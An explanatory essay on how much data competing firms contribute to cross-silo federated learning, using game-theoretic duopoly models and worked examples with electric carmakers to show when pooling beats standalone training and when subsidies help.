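# How much data competing firms contribute to federated learning, and how the pool compares with training alone

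## How firms pool data, and what it means to contribute only part

In federated learning, several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its data on its own computers. They exchange only the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, by a team at Google (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), introduced the method's name and its standard algorithm. The team had mobile phones in mind, because people's photos and messages are useful for training but too private to collect. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025) distinguishes this "cross-device" use from "cross-silo" federated learning, where the participants are a few organisations, such as banks or hospitals, each with a large store of data.

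Organisations in a cross-silo project may sell to the same customers. Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, describe firms that cooperate to train a model and then compete when they use it. The data a firm contributes improves its rivals' products as well as its own, so each firm has to decide whether to join and, if it does, how much of its data to contribute. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market*, study that decision using electric car makers as an example. Cars record how people drive and charge them, and the makers use these records to improve automated driving and smart charging. Suppose one maker, firm 1, holds 64 units of driving data and another, firm 2, holds 36, where a unit might be a hundred hours on the road.

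### One round of training

Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, divide a round into four steps. Both firms download the current model from a central server. Each then trains its copy on its own data, which produces two different models. Each uploads its new parameters, or the changes to them. The server averages the two sets, and the firms download the result to start the next round. The rounds continue until the model stops improving or the firms reach a limit they set beforehand.

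The average is a weighted one. In the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, which they call federated averaging, each participant counts in proportion to the number of examples that it trained on:

new parameter = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the values the two firms upload for a parameter, and n₁ and n₂ are the amounts of data they used. If both firms use all their data, firm 1's weight is 0.64 and firm 2's is 0.36. A parameter equal to 0.50 in firm 1's model and 0.75 in firm 2's then becomes 0.59 in the shared model.

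Averaging two models does not always give a good model. If each firm takes only one training step per round, over all the data it is using, the weighted average of their models equals the model a single computer would get by taking one step on the combined data. When firms take many steps per round, this equality no longer holds, and the method depends on the firms starting each round from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small models that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on 600 images. The average had a much lower error over the full training set than either model alone when both had started from the same random parameters, but it was poor when they had started from different ones.

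In the second step, a firm chooses how much data to supply. The training software runs on whatever examples the firm supplies, and the server receives parameters and a count. Nothing requires firm 1 to supply all 64 units. A firm's holding, D, is the amount of data it has. Its contribution, R, is the amount it lets the shared training use, which can range from zero to D. The rest, D − R, is withheld data. The pool is the sum of the contributions, R₁ + R₂.

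Suppose firm 1 contributes only 28 of its 64 units and firm 2 contributes all 36 of its own. The pool falls from 100 units to 64, and firm 1's weight in the average falls from 0.64 to about 0.44. Withholding data therefore shrinks the pool and shifts the shared model towards the other firm's data. The shift matters little if both fleets drive on the same roads in the same weather.

"Pool" is a slight misnomer, because federated learning doesn't gather the firms' data in one place. Firms could instead share the records themselves. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) analyses that arrangement, in which a firm can give one rival a tenth of its records and another rival half. In ordinary federated learning, a firm can't vary its contribution by rival, because it makes a single contribution that benefits everyone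 who downloads the model.

### Training alone as the benchmark

The alternative to joining is standalone training, in which each firm trains a model only on its own data. Meng and colleagues use this as their benchmark. In their two-firm setting, if either firm refuses to join, both train alone.

For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects. Organisations expected the shared model to beat one trained only on their own data, but some also expected it to match a model trained on everyone's data in one place. One developer found the second expectation "slightly annoying", since the organisations often could not train a model that way anyway. Standalone training is the right comparison for a firm deciding whether to join, because that is what the firm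 would do if it stayed out.

In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) require that each participant receive a model at least as accurate as the one it could train alone from the same data. Their participants do not compete. For competing firms, the condition has to be about profit, because a firm can get a better model and still lose money if its competitor's model improves more.

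### What more data buys

The learning curve, f, describes how training data improves product quality. Quality rises with the amount of data, but each additional unit adds less than the one before (in calculus, f′ > 0 and f″ < 0). A square root has this shape and keeps the arithmetic simple, and Meng and colleagues use it in some of their numerical experiments. On that curve, firm 1's 64 units raise quality by 8 and firm 2's 36 units raise it by 6 when each firm trains alone. Training one model on all 100 units raises quality by 10, which is less than the 14 obtained by adding the two separate gains.

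Measurements on driving software also show diminishing returns from more data. At NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a model on datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours and measured the distance between the car's predicted and actual positions three seconds ahead. Doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours cut this error from 0.936 to 0.912 metres, or less than 3%. They extrapolated that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000, but noted that their estimates had tended to be optimistic. A larger model matched the 8,192-hour error with only about 3,000 hours, so the amount of data needed to reach a given error depends on the model. At the robotaxi company Waymo, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, used up to 50 million driving examples and found that more data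 lowered the error by ever smaller amounts at every model size.

Prediction error differs from the quality a customer pays for, though. When Naumann and colleagues tested their models in a driving simulator, the distance the car covered before leaving the road stopped growing once the training set passed 256 hours. Karimireddy and colleagues also point out that a driving model has no commercial value until it is good enough to pass safety regulation, so the first stretch of data may be worth nothing by itself. Diminishing returns are a fair assumption for firms that already have a working product, but the assumption may not hold for a newcomer with very little data.

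### Two cars in one market

Quality brings in money only through sales, so the analysis needs a model of the market. Meng and colleagues take a standard one from the economists Dixit, Singh and Vives:

pᵢ = vᵢ − qᵢ − γqⱼ

The letter i stands for one firm and j for the other. Firm i sells qᵢ cars at price pᵢ. The quality of its car, vᵢ, is measured in money, as the highest price anyone would pay for it if the rival's car did not exist. The price firm i can charge falls by one unit for each extra car it sells and by γ for each extra car the rival sells, where γ is the substitutability of the two products. At γ = 0 the rival's sales have no effect on this price, and at γ = 1 customers treat the two cars as interchangeable apart from any difference in quality.

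Solving the pair of equations for sales gives, for any γ below 1:

qᵢ = [vᵢ − pᵢ − γ(vⱼ − pⱼ)] / (1 − γ²)

If two firms each sell a car of quality 10 at a price of 4, and γ = 0.5, each sells 4 cars. If firm 2 alone improves its quality to 11 and prices stay the same, it takes sales from firm 1. Firm 2's sales rise to 5.33 and firm 1's fall to 3.33. If both firms receive the improvement, the market grows and each sells 4.67.

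Standalone training raises firm i's quality from vᵢ to vᵢ + f(Dᵢ). Federated learning raises it to vᵢ + f(R₁ + R₂), adding the same amount for both firms. This formula assumes that the firms' data do not overlap. That is optimistic for two fleets that drive the same motorways, and Li and colleagues cite redundancy in driving data as one likely reason extra examples helped less than they might have. Meng and colleagues also assume that better software leaves γ unchanged, and they leave out production costs, so profit is price times sales.

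The firms compete by setting prices at the same time. Their prices can be predicted by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. In the example, each firm earns 16 if both charge 4, but either could earn 16.33 by cutting its price to 3.50 while the other stayed at 4. The prices are in equilibrium at 3.33 each, where each firm earns about 14.8, less than when both charge 4. Both firms may therefore prefer an outcome other than the equilibrium, but they could reach it only by agreement. The same is true when firms choose how much data to contribute.

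The game has three stages. The firms first decide whether to federate and, if both agree, how much each contributes. They then set prices, and finally customers buy. Game theorists solve such a game backward, starting from the last stage. The demand equations give sales at any prices, and sales determine the equilibrium prices for any pair of qualities. Those prices determine each firm's profit for any pair of contributions, and the last step is to use these profits to find which contributions the firms would choose. The order matters because a firm that improves its rival's car should expect the rival to charge a different price for it.

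The model covers only markets in which both firms survive, so the ratio of the higher quality to the lower must be below (2 − γ²)/γ. This limit is 3.5 when γ is 0.5 but only about 1.3 when γ is 0.9, so for close substitutes the analysis applies only to firms of similar quality. The model also assumes that firms compete on price. Colin-Mourre and colleagues instead leave prices out and assume that customers favour the firm with the more accurate model, which suits search engines better than cars.

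### Why shared data invite free riding

Once data exist, one firm can use them without making them less useful to others. An hour of driving data can train firm 1's model, firm 2's model and a shared one, whereas a battery cell can go into only one car. Economists call goods like data non-rivalrous. Karimireddy and colleagues start from this property, which makes sharing attractive.

It also gives each firm a reason to hold back data. Suppose firm 1 contributes its 64 units. Firm 2 could contribute nothing and still download a model worth 8, compared with the 6 it would reach alone. Contributing its 36 units would raise the shared model's worth from 8 to 10.

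Two separate things might stop it from contributing. First, data may cost money to collect or label. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), each participant weighs its labelling cost against what it gains from the joint model. Second, firm 1's car would also improve from 8 to 10. Hospitals in different cities may face only the cost of data. Car makers that already hold their data have no further cost to save, but contributing it would still improve a rival's car.

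Authors use "free riding" in two senses. For Karimireddy and colleagues, a free rider contributes no data but still benefits from the improved model. Meng and colleagues first use the term in a similar sense, for a firm that gains an advantage by contributing less, but later call the smaller firm a free rider even when it contributes all its data. In the example, firm 2 would then gain 4, from 6 to 10, and firm 1 would gain 2, from 8 to 10. Kuo and colleagues' interviewees had the same complaint about partners with little data.

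A contract that fixes contributions can address the first sense, in which a firm withholds data. It cannot help with the second, in which a smaller firm has already contributed all its data. The remaining options are then to compensate the larger firm or to choose a partner of similar size.

### Less information than what?

Meng and colleagues ask whether wary firms might leave the pool with less information than standalone training uses. This could mean less than a single firm would use alone, or less than the total that all the firms would use alone. The quality of the models the firms end up with is a separate question. The numbers below use the square-root curve, on which standalone training is worth 8 to firm 1 and 6 to firm 2.

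| Contributions (firm 1 + firm 2) | Pool | Against firm 1's own 64 | Against firm 2's own 36 | Against the sum, 100 | Quality gain from the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 + 36 | 100 | more | more | equal | 10 |
| 45 + 36 | 81 | more | more | less | 9 |
| 13 + 36 | 49 | less | more | less | 7 |

If the firms contribute 45 and 36, the pool contains less information than their combined data but more than either firm's own data, and both firms finish with better models than they could train alone. If they contribute 13 and 36, the pool contains less information than firm 1's own data but more than firm 2's. Meng and colleagues report that, in their model, each firm contributes all of its own data.

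The total amount of data that firms would use alone matters little to a firm deciding whether to join a pool, but it matters a good deal to a government that wants companies to collect more driving data. If firms' holdings are fixed and free to use, the pool can at most equal this total. If firms have to pay for data, each chooses how much it would use alone, and the pool could be larger or smaller than the total. In the model of Karimireddy and colleagues, a lone firm that finds the project worthwhile gathers data until one more unit would cost more than it adds.

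The quality of the final models also depends on more than the size of the pool. A firm can continue training the downloaded model on data it withheld, which is called local fine-tuning, so its product draws on more than the pooled data. The firms' data may also differ in kind. Huang and colleagues note that a shared model can perform worse for a participant whose data are unlike the others'. This might happen to a carmaker whose cars are driven on snow all winter if its partner's cars never are.

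## Why each firm contributes everything in the basic two-firm model

In the model of Meng and colleagues, a firm that has joined the shared project contributes all its data, even though each unit it adds also improves its rival's car. At every level of substitutability γ below 1, the firm earns more from an improvement in its own car than it loses from an equal improvement in its rival's. A firm that contributes everything can still earn less than it would have by training alone.

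### Prices and profits

Let Vᵢ be the quality of firm i's car after training. It is vᵢ + f(Rᵢ) if the firm trains alone on Rᵢ units of its own data, and vᵢ + f(R₁ + R₂) in the shared project. Given the two firms' qualities, prices and sales follow the same formulas in either case.

Working backward, the last stage is the demand equation from the previous section, with Vᵢ in place of vᵢ. Firm i's profit is its price times its sales:

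Πᵢ = pᵢ × [Vᵢ − pᵢ − γ(Vⱼ − pⱼ)] / (1 − γ²)

A higher price brings in more per car but sells fewer cars. Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives the best price for firm i, given the price its rival charges:

pᵢ = (Vᵢ − γVⱼ + γpⱼ) / 2

So a firm charges more when its own car is better or the rival's is dearer, and less when the rival's car is better. The rival has an equation of the same form. Solving the two together gives the equilibrium price:

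pᵢ = [(2 − γ²)Vᵢ − γVⱼ] / (4 − γ²)

At these prices firm i sells pᵢ / (1 − γ²) cars, and its profit is

Πᵢ = [(2 − γ²)Vᵢ − γVⱼ]² / [(1 − γ²)(4 − γ²)²]

Zanchettin (2003), in *Differentiated duopoly with asymmetric costs*, derives the same formulas for two firms that differ in production cost. The formulas depend only on the gap between what customers would pay for a product and what it costs to make, so lowering a car's production cost has the same effect as improving the car.

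Data affect profit only through the square bracket in the numerator, where the firm's own quality has a weight of 2 − γ² and its rival's quality has a weight of −γ. The limit on the quality ratio guarantees that both firms sell something, which keeps the bracket positive, so any change that raises the bracket also raises profit.

### One more unit of data

Suppose firm i trains alone and uses one more unit of its data. Its own quality rises by f′, the slope of the learning curve, and its rival's quality does not change. The bracketed term rises by (2 − γ²)f′, which is positive, so the firm uses all its data. This is the first lemma of Meng and colleagues.

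In the shared project, one more unit raises both qualities by f′. The bracket gains (2 − γ²)f′ from the firm's own car and loses γf′ to the rival's. The net change is

(2 − γ² − γ)f′ = (1 − γ)(2 + γ)f′

Both factors in front of f′ are positive when 0 ≤ γ < 1, so a firm's profit always rises as it contributes more data. Each firm therefore contributes all its data, Dᵢ, which is the paper's second lemma. The pool is then D₁ + D₂, which is larger than either firm's own dataset as long as both have some data.

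Contributing everything is a firm's best choice however much its rival contributes, which is more than a Nash equilibrium requires. The firm therefore doesn't have to predict what its rival will do, or trust it. The argument assumes only that the learning curve is still rising, not that returns diminish. How fast the curve flattens affects the size of the gain but not its sign.

Competition takes away part of the gain. At γ = 0.3, an extra unit of quality would raise firm 1's bracket by 1.91 if only firm 1 received it, but raises it by 1.61 when both firms receive it. Firm 1 therefore keeps 84% of the effect on its price. This share falls to 71% at γ = 0.5 and 24% at γ = 0.9.

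### A worked example

In one example, firm 1 is better established, with v₁ = 20, and firm 2 has v₂ = 15. Firm 1 holds 30 units of data and firm 2 holds 10. The learning curve is f(x) = √x and γ is 0.3. Meng and colleagues use these values, among others, in their experiments.

If both firms contribute everything, the pool is 40 and each car improves by √40, or about 6.32, which raises the qualities to 26.32 and 21.32. Firm 1's bracket is 1.91 × 26.32 − 0.3 × 21.32, or about 43.88. Dividing by 4 − γ² = 3.91 gives a price of 11.22, and dividing that by 1 − γ² = 0.91 gives sales of 12.33. Firm 1's profit is about 138.4.

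If firm 1 holds back half its data, or 15 units, the pool falls to 25 and each car improves by 5. Firm 1 then charges 10.68, sells 11.73 cars and earns about 125.3. Withholding the data makes firm 2's car worse, as firm 1 might want, but it also lowers firm 1's profit by about 13.

Other combinations follow the same pattern:

| Firm 1 contributes | Firm 2 contributes | Pool | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
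|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 108.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 114.6 | 60.0 |
| 15 | 5 | 20 | 120.2 | 64.0 |
| 15 | 10 | 25 | 125.3 | 67.7 |
| 30 | 5 | 35 | 134.3 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 40 | 138.4 | 77.5 |

Whatever firm 1 contributes, firm 2 earns more with 10 units than with 5. Whatever firm 2 contributes, firm 1 earns most with 30.

Firm 1 contributes everything partly because firm 2 responds by raising its price. When firm 1 increases its contribution from 15 units to 30, firm 2 has a better car to sell and raises its price from 7.85 to 8.40. That makes firm 1's car look cheaper by comparison, and firm 1 can raise its own price by the same 0.55 while selling more cars. A manager at firm 1 who expected firm 2 to keep its old price would overestimate the harm from sharing.

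Firm 1's profit rises by 10% when it contributes everything, but its share of the cars sold falls slightly, from 57.6% to 57.2%, because the same absolute improvement helps the weaker car more. Firm 2's profit rises by 14%. A manager who cared about market share might object to this, but Meng and colleagues assume that firms maximise profit.

Their experiments extend this kind of calculation by plotting the two firms' profits against γ for D₁ equal to 100, 50 and 30, with D₂ fixed at 10, and for three learning curves: √x, ln(x + 1) and 1 − 10e^(−x/100). They trained no models and used no driving data. They describe the plots as validating their results, but these are drawn from the model's formulas and must agree with them, so the plots show only how large the effects are for the chosen numbers. With the logarithmic curve, for instance, firm 1's profit is 113.2 with full contribution and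 109.0 with half, a much smaller difference than with the square root.

The third curve is an odd choice because it is negative until the pool passes about 230 units. The largest pool in the experiments is 110, so training makes both cars worse in every case plotted with this curve. The lemma on contributions still holds because the curve rises with more data, but the curve is clearly not a measurement of how driving software improves.

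### Close substitutes

As γ approaches 1, the factor 1 − γ approaches zero, and if the two cars are equally good, the incentive to contribute shrinks with it. The next table shows the effect of raising both qualities from 20 to 21 when the two firms are identical.

| γ | Price at quality 20 | Each firm's profit at quality 20 | Each firm's profit at quality 21 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 100.00 | 110.25 | 10.25 |
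| 0.3 | 8.24 | 74.53 | 82.17 | 7.64 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 59.26 | 65.33 | 6.07 |
| 0.7 | 4.62 | 41.77 | 46.05 | 4.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 17.40 | 19.18 | 1.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.97 | 2.17 | 0.20 |

The gain falls from about 10 to almost nothing because the price at which each firm sells its cars falls toward zero. Two firms with interchangeable products undercut each other until neither earns anything. The effect on sales changes little, since a shared unit of quality adds between 0.44 and 0.5 to each firm's sales at every γ in the table. Relative to what the firm earns, the gain is 10.25% in every row, so sharing is proportionally as good for a firm in a fiercely competitive market as in a mild one. But when competition is fierce, the gain is so small in money terms that a modest cost of contributing could outweigh it.

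The fading is less complete when one car is better. In the worked example, with all 40 units in the pool, firm 2 sells nothing once γ reaches about 0.93. Meng and colleagues exclude such cases, but Zanchettin analyses them and finds that the weaker firm still limits the price the stronger one can charge. At γ = 1, firm 1 can charge only the difference in quality, which is 5 whatever the size of the pool. It would sell 20 cars with a pool of 25 and about 21.3 with a pool of 40, so its profit would rise from 100 to about 107 and it would still want to contribute everything. Firm 2 would earn nothing either way, so it would have no incentive to contribute or withhold data.

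### More firms, other kinds of competition

Full contribution does not depend on there being exactly two firms. Häckner (2000), in *A Note on Price and Quantity Competition in Differentiated Oligopolies*, solves the same price game for n firms, again reading the top price customers would pay as a measure of quality. In Häckner's formula, raising all n qualities by one unit raises each firm's price by

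(1 − γ) / [2 + (n − 3)γ]

This is positive for every γ below 1, as long as all n firms are selling. At γ = 0.5 it is 0.33 with two firms, 0.17 with five and 0.09 with ten. With more competitors, each firm gains less from a given shared improvement, but it never loses.

Full contribution also does not depend on competition in prices. Some firms commit to an output first, by building a factory of a certain size, and then accept the price at which that output sells. Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, found that firms selling substitutes would commit to quantities if given the choice. Zanchettin's solution for that case implies that one unit of shared quality raises each firm's price and output by 1/(2 + γ). In the worked example, firm 1 would earn about 139.9 by contributing 30 units and 126.6 by contributing 15, nearly the same as under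 price competition. The increase is still a third of a unit at γ = 1, so under quantity competition the incentive to contribute does not vanish when the products are identical.

The result depends on a market that can grow. In the worked example, total sales rise from 20.4 cars to 21.6 when firm 1 contributes everything, because better cars attract spending that would have gone elsewhere. Choné and Linnemer (2020), in *Linear demand systems for differentiated goods*, contrast this kind of demand with Hotelling's model, in which customers sit at different points along a line between two sellers and each buys from one of them. If everyone on the line already buys a car, an equal improvement in both cars changes neither sales nor equilibrium prices, which depend only on the difference between the two qualities. A firm would then gain nothing by contributing, at any degree of competition. Compulsory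 car insurance may be closer to that case than to the one Meng and colleagues analyse.

Economists like the linear equations largely for convenience. Choné and Linnemer trace them to a business game that Martin Shubik and Richard Levitan developed at IBM in the early 1960s, and note that researchers typically use them when they need exact formulas. They also mention a better reason, that the underlying model can approximate more general demand. That makes the direction of the result more believable than any particular profit figure.

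### The assumptions about data

Meng and colleagues wrote in 2024 that competing firms "find it optimal" to contribute everything. *Federated Learning with Free-Riding in a Duopoly Market*, a later paper in the 2025 workshop proceedings *Mechanism Design in Social Networks*, says more cautiously that free riding "does not necessarily discourage" full contribution. The caution is sensible because the derivation relies on four assumptions about the data.

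The firms contribute everything partly because they already hold their data and can use them for free. The profit formula contains no cost of collecting, labelling or contributing data, so any gain justifies contributing another unit. In the worked example, the last unit in the pool adds about 0.80 to firm 1's profit if firm 1 supplies it, and about 0.60 to firm 2's if firm 2 does. Both firms would still contribute everything if each unit cost less than 0.60, but not if it cost more. Nguyen and colleagues study firms that pay to generate extra training data, and find that stronger competition reduces how much they generate. The basic model also fixes the amount of data each firm holds. Each firm contributes up to its limit, Dᵢ, and has no stage at which it could decide to collect more or less.

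The model also assumes that the two datasets do not overlap, which lets the formula add R₁ and R₂. The incentive to contribute stays positive as long as one more unit improves the shared model somewhat, and partly redundant data can do that. The assumption matters more for the effective size of the pool. If all of firm 2's 10 units repeated situations that firm 1's fleet had already recorded, the pool would contain 40 units of data but be worth no more than 30.

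The argument also assumes that the firms benefit equally. Both qualities contain the same term, f(R₁ + R₂), so f′ factors out, leaving 2 − γ − γ², which depends only on γ. If each extra unit instead improved the rival's car k times as much as the firm's own, contributing would be a mistake when 2 − γ² − kγ was negative. At γ = 0.3 the rival would have to gain more than six times as much as the firm for this to happen, but at γ = 0.9 a third more would be enough. Equal benefit is therefore a stronger assumption the more closely the products compete.

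The result depends most on the last assumption, that withheld data are useless to their owner once it has joined. This assumption is also the easiest to miss, because Meng and colleagues never list it. It follows from their formula for quality in the shared project, vᵢ + f(R₁ + R₂). The formula omits the withheld data, Dᵢ − Rᵢ, so a unit that firm 1 withholds from the pool does not improve firm 1's car either. The firm is in effect choosing between sharing a unit and throwing it away, so it shares.

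In the worked example, when firm 1 contributes 15 of its 30 units, it downloads a model trained on 25 units and its car reaches a quality of 25. Training alone on all 30 would have given it a better car, with a quality of 25.48. A real firm in that position would fine-tune the downloaded model locally with the 15 units it kept. Huang, Ke and Liu (2023) include this step in *Duopoly Business Competition in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, where each firm chooses how much data to use in the shared training and then fine-tunes the result on everything it has. A firm can then withhold a unit from its rival and still use it itself.

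## When a firm prefers to train alone

In the model of Meng and colleagues, a firm that has joined gains from every unit of data it contributes, because any unit it withholds is wasted. A firm that stays out trains on all its own data, and its rival gets no benefit from them. A firm can therefore earn more by staying out, even if it would want to contribute all its data once it joined.

Firms that don't compete can simply join if the shared model is more accurate than their own. Zal, Marchioro and Badia, in *Evaluating Coalition Stability in Federated Learning Under Voluntary Client Participation*, simulated ten such participants training on spam emails or motion-sensor recordings. When all ten had good data, full participation was a Nash equilibrium in 95% to 100% of trials, depending on the dataset and the type of model.

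### The larger firm's condition

Suppose firm 1 holds more data than firm 2. If both join and contribute everything, the quality of each car rises above its standalone level by

g₁ = f(D₁ + D₂) − f(D₁) for firm 1

g₂ = f(D₁ + D₂) − f(D₂) for firm 2

Firm 2 starts from less data, so g₂ is the larger gain. Firm 1's profit rises or falls with the bracket (2 − γ²)V₁ − γV₂, where V₁ and V₂ are the two qualities after training. Joining therefore pays for firm 1 only if (2 − γ²)g₁ is greater than γg₂, or

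[f(D₁ + D₂) − f(D₂)] / [f(D₁ + D₂) − f(D₁)] < (2 − γ²)/γ

Meng and colleagues derive this participation condition. The left side is firm 2's gain divided by firm 1's. The right side is the largest ratio at which firm 1 will still participate. This limit is very large when the products barely compete and falls to 1 as they become perfect substitutes.

Firm 2 has the same test with the two gains swapped, so (2 − γ²)g₂ must exceed γg₁. This always holds for γ below 1, because g₂ is greater than g₁ and 2 − γ² is greater than γ. Firm 2, which has less data, therefore always benefits, and the project goes ahead whenever firm 1 agrees.

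The original qualities, v₁ and v₂, cancel out because they are the same whether or not the firms federate. A luxury carmaker and a budget one therefore apply the same test, and only the one with more data might refuse to federate, even if it makes the worse car.

### The worked example again

With v₁ = 20, v₂ = 15, a square-root learning curve and data holdings of 30 and 10, training alone adds 5.48 to the quality of firm 1's car and 3.16 to firm 2's. The shared model adds 6.32 to both. Firm 1 therefore gains 0.85 from joining and firm 2 gains 3.16, which is 3.73 times as much. Firm 1 is better off joining at γ = 0.3, where firm 2's gain can be up to 6.37 times its own before joining hurts it. At γ = 0.5 the limit falls to 3.5, so firm 1 prefers to train alone.

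| γ | Firm 1's profit alone | Firm 1's profit in the project | Firm 2's profit alone | Firm 2's profit in the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 134.2 | 138.4 | 52.6 | 77.5 |
| 0.5 | 119.5 | 118.9 | 34.4 | 55.3 |
| 0.7 | 105.6 | 98.1 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| 0.8 | 99.6 | 86.4 | 4.6 | 15.5 |

At γ = 0.3, both firms join. At γ = 0.5, firm 1 refuses, although joining would reduce its profit by less than 1% and raise firm 2's by more than 60%. Firm 1 would join if firm 2 held at least about 10.6 units of data instead of 10. Meng and colleagues prove that, at any given level of competition, there is a minimum amount of data firm 2 must hold for firm 1 to join.

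In this example, firm 1 refuses to federate when γ is above about 0.48. That cut-off would fall to 0.28 if firm 1 held 50 units and firm 2 still held 10, and to 0.13 if firm 1 held 100. On a square-root curve only the ratio of the holdings matters, so a firm with ten times its rival's data will federate only if the two products hardly compete, however large the datasets are. This is because firm 2's 10 units add little to a model already trained on 100, while firm 1's 100 units greatly improve firm 2's car.

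### An earlier version of the same condition

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, derived the condition for a particular family of learning curves. Huang and colleagues published their duopoly model the same year and called it the first of its kind. Meng and colleagues also present their 2024 paper as the first study of how federated learning forms in a competitive market, although both of these papers came earlier. Their paper adds a condition that holds for any learning curve with diminishing returns and for cars of unequal quality.

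Tsoy and Konstantinov use taxi companies as their example. Better scheduling software lowers the cost of a ride, and a company with n data points has a cost per unit of

c(n) = a + b/n^β

Here a is the cost with a perfect model, and b sets how much a company with little data overspends. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, describes how easy the learning task is. When β is high, a modest dataset removes most of the excess cost, while at a low β more data keep reducing it for longer. The two companies share either all their data or none, and they share only if both expect a higher profit from it.

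If the companies compete on price, company 1 gains from sharing when

(2 − γ − γ²)(n₁^−β − N^−β) > γ(n₂^−β − n₁^−β)

where N is n₁ + n₂. This looks different from the condition of Meng and colleagues, but it is the same inequality. Adding γ(n₁^−β − N^−β) to both sides gives

(2 − γ²)(n₁^−β − N^−β) > γ(n₂^−β − N^−β)

A lower cost has the same effect on profit as a higher quality, so the matching learning curve is f(n) = −b/n^β. This curve rises with n at a falling rate. Its values are negative, but only the differences between them matter. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by b turns the first bracket into g₁ = f(N) − f(n₁) and the second into g₂ = f(N) − f(n₂), which gives (2 − γ²)g₁ > γg₂.

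For firms that commit to quantities instead of prices, the condition is 2g₁ > γg₂. This is easier to satisfy than the condition for firms that set prices, because the coefficient on g₁ is 2 instead of 2 − γ².

Their Theorem 5.2 restates both conditions as a minimum share of the combined data that the other company must hold. The minimum rises with γ, is at least as high under price competition as under quantity competition, and rises with β. Larger firms are therefore more willing to share when competition is weaker and when the task is harder. (The discussion after the theorem at one point pairs a bigger γ with less similar products. That is a slip, and the theorem itself has it the right way round.)

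The table shows the size of these effects with holdings fixed at 30 and 10. It gives the value of γ above which the larger firm refuses, for two of Meng and colleagues' three curves and two from Tsoy and Konstantinov's family of curves.

| Learning curve | Cut-off γ, price competition | Cut-off γ, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|
| √n | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| ln(n + 1) | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| −b/√n (β = 0.5, harder task) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
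| −b/n (β = 1, easier task) | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The shape of the learning curve matters much more here than whether firms set prices or quantities. On an easy task, firm 1 learns most of what there is to learn from its own 30 units of data, so firm 2's data are worth little to it. The square root is the curve in the table most favourable to pooling, so the cut-offs in the worked example also lean towards pooling. A manager would need to estimate the company's own learning curve before relying on any of them.

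Booking records from the travel site Expedia also suggest that firms gain more from sharing data when the task is harder. Colin-Mourre and colleagues trained models to predict which of 100 groups of hotels a customer would book from, then calculated what firms would gain under a negotiated sharing contract. The gains ranged from 8% to 68% of profit. They were larger when the model had to be right on its first guess than when it was allowed five guesses, and larger when the firms started with similar amounts of data. Because the contract is designed to give every firm the same percentage gain, the calculation shows how much firms could gain but not whether a large firm would agree to pool all its data.

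### More than two firms

With three or more firms, some may federate while others stay out. Tsoy and Konstantinov simulated this as a sequence of proposals. They drew each firm's dataset size from a normal distribution and let the firm with the most data propose a group first. The firms it invited answered in order of size, and a single refusal blocked the group. If everyone accepted, the members shared all their data and left the game. The remaining firm with the most data then made its proposals. Tsoy and Konstantinov assumed that the firms compete on quantity, and found each outcome by working backward from the last possible move.

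They repeated this 10,000 times for each setting, with three or four firms in the main experiments, and recorded the average number of firms per group. Groups became smaller as γ or β rose, as in the two-firm case. The many repetitions make the averages precise, but every run uses the same assumed demand and cost formulas, so the simulations extend the two-firm result to larger markets of the same kind without providing evidence about real markets.

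In an alternative version, each firm decides whether to sign a treaty, and the signatories share data only with each other. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that a firm always wants to sign if the other signatories together hold more data than it does. So if some firms share and others stay out, the firms that stay out are those with the most data. The smaller firms in an industry could plausibly form a project together, and their pooled data might still be less than the market leader's.

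### Paying the larger firm to join

Firm 2 could pay firm 1 to join, which works if firm 2's gain is larger than firm 1's loss. At γ = 0.5 in the worked example, any payment between about 0.7 and 20.9 leaves both firms better off. At γ = 0.7, the payment has to be between 7.5 and 15.6. At γ = 0.8, no payment works, because the project lowers the firms' combined profit from 104.2 to 101.9.

Meng and colleagues prove that subsidies work only in an intermediate range. Below it firm 1 joins without being paid, and above it firm 2 cannot afford to compensate firm 1. With 10 units for firm 2, the ranges are:

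| Firm 1's data | Firm 1 joins unpaid | A subsidy can work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | γ below 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.78 |
| 50 | γ below 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.74 |
| 100 | γ below 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.69 |

As firm 1 holds more data, the range in which it joins without payment shrinks much faster than the upper limit for a subsidy falls. A payment is therefore most useful when the firms hold very unequal amounts of data.

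The cars' original qualities affect the upper limit on γ, although they don't affect firm 1's decision to join unpaid. Two firms that sell close substitutes earn more in total when their products differ in quality, because they undercut each other less. In the worked example, federating reduces the quality gap to 5, compared with 7.3 if the firms train alone. If firm 2's car had also started at a quality of 20, a subsidy would work up to γ = 0.92.

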